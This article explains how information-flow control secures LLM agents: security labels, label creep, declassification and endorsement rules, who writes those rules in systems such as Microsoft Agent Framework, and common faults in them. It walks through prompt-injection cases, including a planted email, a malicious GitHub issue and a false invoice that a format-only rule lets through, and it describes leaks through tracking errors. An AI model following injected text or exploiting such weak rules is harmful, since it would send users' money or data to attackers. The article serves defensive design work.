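# Declassification rules in information-flow control for LLM agents: who writes them, how they are reviewed and whether they can be generated

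## Labels, lattices and why exceptions are needed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can search files, read email, send messages or move money. Information-flow control secures an agent by attaching a label to each piece of data. The label records who may read the data and whether an attacker could have influenced it, and the system checks labels before running any tool with real consequences. Computer scientists developed this method in the 1970s for shared and military computers, and researchers now apply it to agents.

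Applied strictly, the checks also block much of the work people want agents to do. A usable system therefore needs exceptions, which researchers call declassification rules, that let some data count as less restricted than its label indicates. Someone has to write each rule, and everyone who relies on the agent has to trust that rule.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

Most agents run in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) models this loop step by step. A program sends the language model the conversation and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a proposed tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to pass to it. The model does not run tools itself, so the program decides whether to execute the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.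 This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

On every pass, the program flattens the whole conversation into a single string, so the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model through the same channel. Nothing in the string forces the model to treat only the request as an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in data that the agent will read, and the model follows the text as an instruction. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

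*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a command-line shell for agents, assumes that the attacker cannot alter the model, the system message or the tool descriptions. The attacker can plant content in what a tool fetches, such as a product review or a message in the user's inbox, and can observe some effects, such as a request arriving at a web server the attacker runs. Filters that scan for suspicious text make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a small formal language for writing agents, calls filtering an arms race because each detector prompts attackers to find a new way around it. Information-flow control instead relies on where data came from, regardless of what it contains.

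In the running example, a user tells an assistant to pay the £420 print-shop invoice in the inbox. The assistant has an inbox tool and a payment tool. The amount comes from the user, but the account number appears only in the email. Anyone can send mail to that inbox, so the system labels the message untrusted. The payment tool accepts only a trusted account number, because otherwise a stranger could redirect the money by sending an email.

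### Labels and how they combine

The mathematics comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of security classes (the labels), a relation specifying when information may flow from one class to another, and an operator that gives the class of combined data.

In the simplest labeling scheme for agents, integrity has two values, trusted and untrusted, and confidentiality has two, public and secret. Pairing them gives four labels. The user's request is (trusted, public) by default. The contents of a company database are (trusted, secret), a public web page is (untrusted, public), and a private email from an outside sender is (untrusted, secret).

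The order on these labels, written ⊑, means "may flow to". Public data may flow to secret places and trusted data to untrusted places, but not the reverse. Untrusted is above trusted because higher labels are more restricted. Trusted data can go anywhere that untrusted data can, but untrusted data cannot enter places such as the payment tool. The label (trusted, public) is at the bottom and may flow anywhere, while (untrusted, secret) is at the top. The order is only partial because neither (trusted, secret) nor (untrusted, public) may flow to the other.

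When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A paragraph that mixes the company database with a web page is as secret as the database and as doubtful as the page.

Denning argued that any consistent rule for labelling combined data must use the join, which is the lowest label at or above the label of each ingredient. Suppose a policy let a program store a + b in c but forbade it to store a alone. A programmer could set b to zero and store a anyway, so the label of a combination must be at or above the label of each ingredient. It need not be any higher, because if a and b may each flow to c separately, a program can copy both to c and combine them there. An order in which every pair of labels has a join and a greatest lower bound is a lattice,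 though Costa and colleagues point out that agents need only the join.

Two levels of confidentiality are often too coarse, so both Costa and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also use labels that list the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to

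{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dan} = {Ben, Chloe}

A label with fewer readers is higher. Notation varies between papers. *APPA* (2026), which describes another agent system, reverses this order and writes the same rule as a "meet", which intersects the reader sets and keeps the lower of two trust levels.

Labels take effect at sinks, which are the tool calls and channels that have consequences. Kim and colleagues review two basic policies. The integrity policy allows an action only if all its relevant arguments and the context in which the model proposed it are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. A designer can set these requirements separately for each argument. In Costa and colleagues' system, for example, a messaging tool can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text, such as web search results, in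 the message body.

### Noninterference and label creep

The ideal behind all this is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for systems with many users. A group G of users does not interfere with a group G′ if nothing that G does changes what anyone in G′ sees. As a formula:

out(u, w) = out(u, w∖G), for every command sequence w and every user u in G′

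Here w is a sequence of commands from all users, w∖G is w with G's commands removed, and out(u, w) is what user u sees after w has run. To protect secrets, let G be the people who handle them and G′ the public. To protect integrity, let G be the possible attackers and G′ the people who depend on trusted results. In the integrity reading that Garby and colleagues give for their own setting, attacker-controlled input can influence only the parts of the result labelled untrusted.

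In the invoice example, G is everyone who can send mail to the inbox, and u is the bank, which sees the payment orders. Noninterference requires the bank to receive the same orders whether or not the emails exist. Without the emails, the assistant doesn't have the account number and cannot pay the print shop, so it must not pay when the emails are there either. No assistant, however capable, could both complete the task and satisfy noninterference.

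The conflict is much older than agents. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) list ordinary programs that noninterference rejects. One computes an average from a secret table of salaries. Another sells information and reveals it once the buyer has paid. Noninterference rejects even a password checker, because a refused login reveals that the guess was wrong.

Some agent systems give a weaker guarantee than noninterference even before anyone writes an exception. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies data from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which a program's choice reveals the data. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, someone who sees b may learn about a, even on a run where the assignment never happens. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that there are no forbidden explicit flows. Someone who sees which tools their agent calls,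 and in what order, might still infer something about the secrets it has read. They argue that closing this gap would essentially mean banning every tool call with public effects after any call that may read secrets. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for their language, though it allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes, and they too had to add a construct for exceptions.

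In a working agent, this strictness means that labels only rise, because a join is never lower than the labels it combines. The model reads the entire conversation on each pass, and it is hard to trace which words shaped its output, so the cautious choice is to give the output the join of all the labels in the conversation. The invoice task starts at (trusted, public). When the assistant opens the inbox, the message enters the conversation and makes it untrusted. Every later proposal from the model is then untrusted as well, even a rent payment for which the user dictated both the amount and the account number. Trying again does not help if the failed attempt stays in the conversation, because the new attempt inherits the old label.

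Researchers call this build-up label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that could not declassify data. They found that arranging the agents better reduces the resulting loss of useful work but cannot fully prevent it. Costa and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, and the policy then blocked actions such as scheduling a transfer. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behaviour, which is correct under the label rules.

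*Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing which inputs flow into a model's output, uses "label creep" more narrowly, for labels that come from inputs with no influence on the output. The blocked rent payment is creep in this sense because the invoice email contributed nothing to it, and better tracking could clear the payment without an exception. The invoice payment would still need an exception, because its account number comes from the email and even perfect tracking would label that number untrusted.

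Isolation has the same problem. A quarantined model is a language model that reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. The assistant could ask one to extract the account number, then pass the number along without reading the email, so that the decision to pay stays trusted. But in the system that *SPA* (2026) describes, a quarantined model's output inherits the combined label of its inputs, so that an attacker's text cannot become trusted by passing through the model. The number is therefore still untrusted when it reaches the payment tool, and the tool rejects it. The payment goes through if the user reads the number and types it into the chat, but then the user has made the exception by hand.

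### Declassification and endorsement

Every exception moves data down the lattice, along one axis or the other. Declassification in the strict sense relaxes confidentiality by making secret data public or adding someone to its list of readers. Endorsement relaxes integrity by making untrusted data trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats both as controlled exceptions for agents that could not otherwise finish legitimate tasks, where declassification permits specified releases and endorsement covers selected data for a defined purpose. To pay the invoice, the assistant needs the account number to be endorsed. If the user also wanted it to send the print shop a bank statement as proof of payment, the statement would have to be declassified.

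Researchers use "downgrading" as the collective term for declassification and endorsement. The sections below use "declassification rule" for both, and "endorsement" when only integrity is at stake.

A system can keep confidentiality and integrity separate. Garby and colleagues prove that in their language no endorsement can cause a leak of secrets, even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. A careless endorsement could still cause other harm, such as a payment of £420 to a thief.

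Resistance to prompt injection depends mainly on endorsement. Injected text does its damage by steering a tool call, which the integrity check is meant to block. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality policy alone limits the effect of an injection, by keeping data from unauthorised readers, but does not prevent it, because untrusted content can still influence the call. An endorsement turns off the integrity check for the data it covers. If it covers too much, the attacker's text is treated as trusted and the check does not block it.

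Declassification in the strict sense still matters when the attacker wants to steal data, because injected text can trigger a permissive release rule. Robust declassification connects confidentiality with integrity by requiring that an attacker have no influence over whether the system releases data or which data it releases.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted existing definitions of safe release by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest that the same questions apply to endorsement. The table pairs their examples with the choices that someone writing a rule for the invoice would have to make.

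| Question | Releasing a secret | Endorsing the invoice's account number |
|---|---|---|
| What | At most four digits of a credit card number | The account number alone, or the whole email |
| Who | The owner of the data, free of an attacker's influence | The user, a developer or a model, but not the sender of the email |
| Where | Only at marked points in the code, or only through a designated declassifier | Only in the account field of the payment tool |
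| When | Only after the buyer has paid | Only after a check of the email's digital signature |

A rule can control one aspect of an information flow well and fail to control another. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop's policy allows its log to record up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The policy limits what the log may reveal but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can collect the entire number by asking for different digits at different purchases, even though each release obeys the policy. A rule that endorses exactly one account number per invoice has a similar flaw if any sender can supply the number.

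They considered adding "why" as a further question but decided against it because, in their view, the reasons for a release belong to an application's design, before anyone writes code. That seems fair for a payroll program. It fits an agent less well, because the reason for endorsing a particular account number is a request that the user typed a minute ago, and the developer who configured the payment tool never saw it.

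Sabelfeld and Sands also propose several sanity checks for definitions of security. One is that adding a declassification to a secure program should never make the program count as insecure. This is sensible, since an exception exists to permit something, but it means that under a definition that passes this check, an added exception can never count as one too many. A proof of security under such a definition shows that data escapes the ordinary restrictions only through the exceptions. The people who write and review the exceptions still have to judge whether they are wise.

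## Who writes declassification rules today

In current agent systems, labels, tool descriptions, configuration files and approval buttons determine whether restricted data is let through, and different people create each of these. The systems rarely contain anything called a declassification rule.

### Where release decisions sit

The table lists the main places. The middle column shows a decision in each that would help the assistant pay the print shop's invoice.

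| Place | Decision that would let the payment through | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a data source | Mail from the print shop's address is trusted | Tool author or application developer, sometimes a vendor |
| Tool contract | The tool that extracts account numbers returns trusted data | Tool author, sometimes corrected by an administrator |
| Check at a sink | The payment tool accepts an untrusted account number | Application developer or administrator |
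| Sanitizer or validator | A number that matches the company's supplier records counts as trusted | Application developer |
| Allow-list of recipients | The assistant may pay any account on this list | Administrator or developer, sometimes the end user |
| Approval setting | The assistant may pay if the user clicks "allow" | The developer turns it on and the end user answers |

Labels on data sources are the easiest to overlook. If outsiders can get text into a source, marking it trusted has the same effect as endorsing everything it will ever return, before anyone has seen it. Strictly speaking, a source's first label does not lower an existing label, because the data had none.

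Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how Microsoft worked with GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues, to add labels to the server that connects agents to the site. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. This is a reasonable default, since strangers cannot normally post in a private repository, but it assumes that everyone who can post there, and everything they might paste in, can be trusted. If a company's support staff copy customer complaints into private issues, the customers' text is labelled trusted under a rule the company did not write but adopted by switching the labels on.

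A tool contract describes what a tool reads, what it changes and what it needs from its inputs. The *APPA* system relies on such contracts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes contracts that list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. The paper warns that such descriptions go out of date. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, it discloses something new even though its name and arguments stay the same.

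Some tool authors already publish rough descriptions of their tools' behavior that could serve as security rules, though they don't intend them that way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets authors attach hints about whether a tool only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Microsoft suggests deriving policies from these hints, so a hint filled in carelessly could produce a faulty security rule. For example, a read-only tool that stays within a closed system could run unconditionally, and results from tools that reach the outside world would be untrusted.

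Checks at sinks can contain releases too. Microsoft's sample policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel has three outcomes:

- If the context is trusted, the policy allows the message, even when some members of the channel are not among the permitted readers of its content.
- If the context is untrusted but every member may read the content, the policy also allows it.
- If the context is untrusted and some members may not read the content, the policy asks a human and names the people who would gain access.

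Microsoft presents this as robust declassification, because injected text cannot trigger a release without a person's agreement. In practice the policy has two authors, since whoever wrote it authorised all releases from trusted contexts in advance and the user decides the remaining cases one at a time.

Application developers usually write the validators and allow-lists. In its general safety guidance for agent builders, Microsoft tells developers to treat any argument the model chooses as untrusted and to compare it with known good values, for instance by checking that a file path lies inside a permitted directory. Such a check becomes a declassification rule only when someone configures the system to let a value through because it passed. Until then, an account number that passes the check still carries an untrusted label. How much the rule releases depends on the check. If the check only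 confirms that the account is on a list of approved suppliers, an attacker cannot send money to an unlisted account but can still choose which supplier receives it.

All these places matter because the software that enforces labels assumes that what is written there is correct. Zhou and Zhang compare agent security mechanisms by what each one's guarantee depends on. In their comparison, systems that track labelled values through a program depend on the release rules, systems that follow data across tasks, browsers and agents depend on the accuracy of the labels, and systems that use endorsement to continue blocked work depend on the authority to grant exceptions. They add that checking a rule correctly is not enough if the check uses a wrong description of the data or the action.

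### Authors and enforcement in production systems

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) provides the broadest count of who writes agent security policy. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 widely used agent products and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. The products include coding assistants, agents that operate a computer, and business platforms. Its information on the products comes from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so the count misses anything that vendors keep private. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and agreed on a scheme. One of them then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

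Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 products let someone set the agent's scope, such as the directories and websites it may use. Fifteen ask for approval during a task, and 14 let someone write a policy. None let anyone label data or tools by how much they can be trusted, although eight of the papers propose it. In those papers, a developer or administrator most often assigns the labels at deployment. In others, end users or security experts assign them, and in one the system proposes labels for a person to verify.

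The study's figure of zero covers only mechanisms in which a person takes part, so it leaves out rules that a vendor builds in invisibly. For instance, Wang and colleagues exclude Salesforce's agent platform, which labels data internally, because users cannot see the labels. The study therefore provides little evidence about vendors as rule authors. It also predates the labelling feature that Microsoft released for developers in May 2026.

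Most of the written policies in the study come from developers and administrators, usually as configuration files or program code. End users write four of the production policy layers, where a layer is one policy mechanism within a product. These are the instruction file and the list of blocked commands in Claude Code, the rules files in Cursor, and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Security specialists or administrators set policy through the consoles of Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock. In four of the academic papers, a language model writes the policy and a human reviews it, but no production layer works that way.

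Enforcement varies much more than authorship. With the weakest enforcement, a policy is plain text in the model's prompt, and only the model's tendency to comply upholds it. Wang and colleagues report that 5 of 14 production layers work like this. An injected instruction that contradicts such a policy targets the same model that is supposed to enforce it. In other products, a separate program reads the policy and blocks forbidden calls without consulting a model, as with Codex's rules and Gemini CLI's policy files. Others rely on the operating system or the cloud platform, which would be hardest for an attacker to bypass.

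The figure of 5 in 14 is approximate. The study names only four layers that rely on the model following instructions: Claude Code's instruction file, Cursor's rules files, instructions embedded in skills, and the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin. The last two do not appear in its table of production layers, which has 14 rows covering 11 products. It still seems safe to conclude that a sizeable share of deployed policy relies on the model following instructions.

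Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default, because they write in natural language, while developers have access to the programs that enforce rules strictly. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because two of the four layers that end users write, Claude Code's blocked commands and Copilot CLI's flags, are strictly enforced. These two layers can express only limited rules, such as which tools or commands the agent may run. A user could forbid the payment tool with a flag. To allow it only for invoices from known suppliers, the user would have to add a sentence to an instruction file, which the model may not follow, or ask a developer to write the rule in code.

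Approval prompts also create rules. Many products offer an "always allow" button that authorises the same action from then on. The products in the study expose no trust labels, so clicking the button does not formally declassify anything, but it does determine whether data may reach a sink, as a declassification rule would. The user writes this standing rule in the middle of a task, often after seeing only a raw command. Such permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most products let users widen an agent's scope during a session but not narrow it, and they name only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw as exceptions that allow any narrowing.

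### What a developer annotates in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced label checking as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is based on FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues that can hide untrusted data from the main model by storing it in variables. In the study's classification, FIDES needs a security expert to assign its labels, but in the released version the application's developer assigns them.

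Microsoft's security documentation for the feature divides the work between the developer and middleware, which is code that runs before and after each tool call. The middleware combines labels and blocks calls. The developer decides what label data starts with and what each sink will accept. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues, with tools to read an issue, read a file, write a file and post a comment. The developer makes these decisions:

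| Tool | Annotation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Result is untrusted, and public or private depending on the repository | Reading an issue makes the context untrusted |
| Read an issue | On the list `allow_untrusted_tools` | The agent can call it in any context |
| Read a file | Result is private | Reading a file makes the context private |
| Write a file | `accepts_untrusted` is false | Blocked once the context is untrusted |
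| Post a comment | `max_allowed_confidentiality` is public | Blocked once the context is private |

In Microsoft's example attack, a stranger writes an issue telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. If the agent reads the file, the file's label makes the context private, and the middleware blocks the comment. If the stranger had instead told the agent to overwrite a file, the middleware would have blocked that because the context was untrusted.

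A tool's results can get integrity labels in three ways. Preferably, the developer labels each item the tool returns, so that one call can return both trusted and untrusted items. The developer can instead use the `source_integrity` setting to declare a single integrity level for everything the tool returns. If the developer does neither, the result inherits the combined label of the tool's inputs.

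The `source_integrity` setting replaces the usual rule that output is no more trusted than input. Microsoft therefore advises using it only for tools that bring in new data, not for tools that transform already labelled data. If a developer declared the output of a text formatter trusted, any email that passed through the formatter would come out trusted. The setting would then be a very broad endorsement rule, though it looks like a description of the tool.

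When developers specify nothing, the defaults apply. According to the documentation, a tool result with no label counts as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. That is true for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality because public is the least restrictive label. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from posting them in a public comment.

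The default was different in the launch announcement. If a developer forgot to label a tool, the framework treated it as trusted and public, so a developer could endorse a source by accident. Microsoft asked developers in the announcement whether a stricter setting would be worthwhile, and presumably changed the default later.

The documentation is less clear about unannotated sinks. It describes `allow_untrusted_tools` as the set of tools that may run in an untrusted context, which suggests that the middleware blocks all others. But in the worked example, the agent reads the malicious issue and then the password file, even though the file reader is not on the list. It is therefore safer to annotate every consequential tool.

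When a call breaks a policy, the middleware blocks it by default and returns an error. The developer can instead have the middleware send the user an approval request, which names the tool and the label that caused the problem and lets the user override the block. Microsoft lists as a limitation that these requests are coarse and don't show the user the full reasoning behind the labels. The developer can also keep the labels but turn enforcement off, in which case the middleware logs the calls it would have blocked, and these calls are candidates for exceptions. Microsoft recommends starting this way with existing agents and turning enforcement on once the rate of false alarms is acceptable.

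Suppose a developer built the invoice assistant with this feature, labelled the inbox untrusted and set the payment tool to refuse untrusted contexts. With hiding turned off, so that the main model reads the email directly, the middleware would block the payment. The developer could change the outcome in several places:

- In the inbox tool, label mail from the print shop's address as trusted. This endorses everything in such mail, and it fails if an attacker can forge the address.
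- In the payment tool, accept untrusted contexts. This endorses account numbers from any email at all.
- In the configuration, turn on approval requests. The user then decides about this payment, and has to notice if the account number is wrong.

Only the approval request looks like an exception to the person who sees it. The other two changes are ordinary edits to a tool, and neither uses the word "endorse".

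### Annotations at a gateway

Many organisations use tools that they did not write and cannot easily edit. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a system that moves the labels to a gateway, which is a program between the agent and all of its MCP tools. Each tool must have two labels, each set to high or low, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. Optional annotations describe what the tool needs to work, such as network access, particular directories or permission to run other programs.

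Ntousakis considers the tool's developer best placed to write these annotations, because the developer knows what the tool is meant to read and write. Administrators who deploy the tool can add or change annotations, for example to tighten a label that the developer set too loosely or loosen one that is too restrictive. They also attach policies to the gateway.

The SAMOS gateway tracks one confidentiality level for the whole session. In the only attack Ntousakis works through, a user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and a planted issue contains instructions to copy information from the owner's private repositories into a public file. Reading the issues marks the session as low, so the gateway blocks the agent when it tries to read a private repository. This stops the leak, but it also blocks users with a good reason to combine public and private material in one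 session. Ntousakis suggests separate sessions with separate agents for such work in future.

The thesis also gives an example of a conditional declassification rule, though it doesn't call it one. A policy may let data flow from a highly confidential tool to a less confidential one if the receiving tool has no access to the file system or the network. The administrator writes the rule, but whether the condition holds depends on what the tool's developer declared. Ntousakis proposes turning the declarations into restrictions on the container in which the tool runs, so that a tool declared to have no network access cannot reach the network.

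Because the labels apply to tools, a tool that reads both public and private repositories has no single correct label. Ntousakis suggests that the tool report the confidentiality of each result it returns, or that its author split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. Both remedies require changing the tool, which a gateway might have been expected to make unnecessary.

SAMOS would not protect the invoice payment, because its labels cover confidentiality but not integrity. Ntousakis names manual annotation as the main limitation, since it may not scale and different deployments may label the same tool differently. Ntousakis counts more than 16,000 registered MCP servers and leaves automatic inference of the annotations to future work.

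Microsoft's own gateway for MCP tools can express more but takes more work to set up. According to Microsoft, someone adding a server must specify the structure of each tool's results, write a Python function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. The labelling function is part of the trusted computing base, the code and rules that must be correct for the security guarantee to hold. A mistake in it can therefore release data, just as a mistake in the policy can.

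### Labels on individual fields

Labelling the fields inside a result would allow narrower exceptions than labelling whole tools. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a system called ARM that does this. ARM checks every tool call against a record of where the data in it came from. When a tool returns a structured result, such as a contact record, each field can have its own trust level. The integrator, meaning the person who connects the tool to ARM, supplies these levels in a map from field names to trust levels. For a field named k in a result d,

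trust(k) = map(k) if the map has an entry for k, and trust(d) otherwise

In Chinaei's example, a contact record contains a trusted name and an email address that came from outside. ARM would let the agent use the name but blocks an attempt to send mail to the address. A simpler comparison system, which checked only that a value had appeared earlier in the session, let the mail go out. Chinaei constructed this scenario by hand and set the labels correctly, so the test shows what field labels can do when written well, but not how often integrators would write them well.

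If the integrator supplies no map, every field inherits the level of the whole record, and Chinaei acknowledges that field tracking then adds no security. When there is a map, the formula lets an entry lower a field's level or raise it above its record's, and raising it is an endorsement. If an integrator marked the account number trusted in every invoice record, the print shop's payment would go through, but so would payments to any thief who can send an invoice.

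Chinaei would prefer that a trusted validator explicitly raise a value's trust after checking it, but leaves the design of this step as an open problem. The validator would have to be outside the language model's control and resist manipulation. Chinaei suggests one possible approach, a permission that leaves an audit trail and applies only to specific values or transformations. For the invoice, the permission might cover one account number that matches the company's supplier records. A developer would still have to write the matching rule, and someone would have to keep the records correct.

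## How one wrong rule lets injected data through

A developer who wants the assistant to pay the print shop without anyone retyping the account number might write a rule that endorses any account number in a valid format. The rule would also label an attacker's account number as trusted, even though it seems careful because it rejects free text and mistyped numbers.

### The invoice payment, label by label

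In this example, a quarantined model again extracts the account number, so the main model never reads the email. The table compares two inboxes, one containing the print shop's invoice and the other containing an attacker's imitation of it with the attacker's account number.

| Step | Genuine invoice | False invoice | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a £420 payment to the print shop | Same request | Same request | (trusted, public) |
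| The inbox tool returns the message | From the print shop | From the attacker | (untrusted, secret) |
| The quarantined model extracts the account number | Print shop's number | Attacker's number | (untrusted, secret) |
| The format rule endorses the number | Print shop's number | Attacker's number | (trusted, secret) |
| The payment tool joins the labels of the call and its arguments | Pays the print shop | Pays the attacker | (trusted, secret) |

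The decision to pay and the amount both come from the user's request, so the final join is

(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (trusted, secret)

The payment tool checks only the integrity label, which is trusted, so it pays. Every step after the rule works correctly, but both payments carry the same labels, so no later label check can distinguish them. Without the rule, the tool would have refused both.

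The attack works without any model obeying a planted instruction. The quarantined model correctly returned the number in the message, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none. If the attacker instead planted text that made the quarantined model return a different number, the labels would be the same.

Stricter format checks do not help. The check digits in an international account number catch typing errors, but a thief's real account number has correct check digits too. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this kind of failure "authority laundering", in which data that should serve only as evidence is able to choose or trigger an action. For example, a coding agent may use a build log to find out which file failed, but text in the log should not be able to mark a change as approved, even though "approved" is a valid entry in the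 approval field. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies how agents disclose private data through tool calls, also distinguishes between the values a tool's input format accepts and the values the agent is authorised to use.

### Checking the number against a supplier register

A better rule uses the company's register of suppliers and their account numbers. It endorses a number n from an email only if

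n = register(print shop)

and only for the account field of this payment. The supplier's name has to come from the user's request, or a message could redirect the payment to another supplier.

With the false invoice, the comparison fails, so the number stays untrusted and the payment tool rejects it. An attacker might still delay the payment by confusing the assistant about which invoice to use, but cannot choose who receives the money.

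The repaired rule resembles the releases in Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI). A model may propose a value, but the value stays untrusted until trusted code puts it into a standard form, checks it against a trusted snapshot of the relevant records and issues a release for one destination field. A release for a file path, for instance, cannot authorise the choice of tool or a later software installation.

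Once the company has a register, the assistant could take the number from there instead of from the email. The register is already trusted, so no endorsement would be needed. Comparing the two numbers would still be useful, because a mismatch could mean that the invoice is false or that the supplier has changed banks. A new supplier is harder to handle because it has no entry in the register, so someone must decide whether to believe the number in the invoice.

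The rule also depends on how the company maintains the register. If staff or another agent update it from emails announcing new bank details, an attacker can get an account number into the register first, and the rule will then endorse it. The matching code has to be correct, and the assistant has to connect "print shop" with the right entry. If the amount also came from the invoice, it would need its own check.

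A correct account number does not justify paying twice, so CXI requires separate permission for the call itself, and that permission can be used only once. Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 runs of coding tasks. The agent completed 231 of them safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The guarantee assumes that the developer's validators are adequate, so these figures do not show how often developers would check only a value's format when they needed to check it against a register.

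### Common faults in rules

The format rule has one of six common faults. The table shows how each could occur in the invoice assistant.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope too wide | The rule endorses the whole email when the task needs one number |
| Wrong source label | The inbox tool labels all mail trusted |
| Check of form taken for a check of meaning | The rule accepts any well-formed account number |
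| Trigger under the attacker's control | The assistant sends a bank statement to any supplier who asks for proof of payment |
| Release that outlives its purpose | The assistant saves the endorsed number and reuses it in later tasks |
| Unintended exception in the tracking code | Copying the number into a sentence removes its untrusted label |

Wide rules are tempting because they save work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that can ask the user to endorse an email before opening it. In the paper's example, a harmless email lists ten tasks, each needing a tool call with consequences. Endorsing the email takes one confirmation, while approving the calls separately would take ten. But if someone else had added a line to the email, the single confirmation would cover that line too.

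Kolluri and colleagues chose not to give Prudentia a similar option for declassifying secrets. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and that approving individual calls accounts for this better than a blanket release. The same argument seems to apply to endorsement, at least for long emails that quote several people.

A wrong source label is harder to find because the system never records an exception. Chinaei's ARM gives each tool call the lowest trust level among the data it derives from. A source wrongly marked as trusted never lowers that level, so ARM cannot detect the mistake. Chinaei acknowledges that this design shifts the burden to whoever assigns trust when data enters the system. *APPA* limits one version of the problem by capping how favourable a label a classifier may give to data of unknown origin.

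Some systems attach conditions to releases so that they do not outlast their purpose. *MNC* (2026), a design for communication between private agents, specifies each release's purpose, recipient, lifetime, permitted fields and permitted onward destinations, and whether anyone may save the data to memory. Data derived from a release can have tighter conditions but not looser ones. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend their own abilities, allows each release only once, for a particular actor, sink, payload and policy version. It does not control what the recipient does afterwards. Such conditions would also suit endorsements, since a supplier's account number that is right in March may be wrong by June.

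Errors in the tracking code create exceptions that nobody wrote as rules. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a fuller account of their LLMbda calculus, reports several such errors in CaMeL. CaMeL is an agent design by Debenedetti and colleagues in which a model writes a program from the user's request and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. In one of the errors, the interpreter marks text as trusted after the program inserts an untrusted value into a fixed string. An account number could therefore lose its untrusted label without any endorsement.

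Another error leaks secrets through the implicit flows that Denning described. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program actually changes that variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. For example, suppose two public flags, A and B, both start as true. The program sets A to false if the user's bank balance is above a threshold, then sets B to false if A is still true. B therefore ends up true exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case the program never changed B, so B keeps its public label, and an email sent only when B is true reveals that the balance is high.

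Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track labels, so repeated runs could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

### Robust declassification

Much of the theory of safe exceptions concerns triggers that an attacker controls. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the condition of robust declassification, and *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) adapted it to a programming language. If an attacker cannot influence whether a system releases data or what it releases, an active attacker, who changes data and watches the results, learns no more than a passive one, who only watches.

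Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a one-line program:

if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can set x decides whether the program releases z, and one who can get another secret copied into z decides what the program releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can do neither.

In the invoice assistant, x might be the decision to send proof of payment, and z the document the assistant attaches. If any supplier can trigger the release by asking, the attacker controls x. If the user decides whether to send proof but the email names the file to attach, the attacker controls z.

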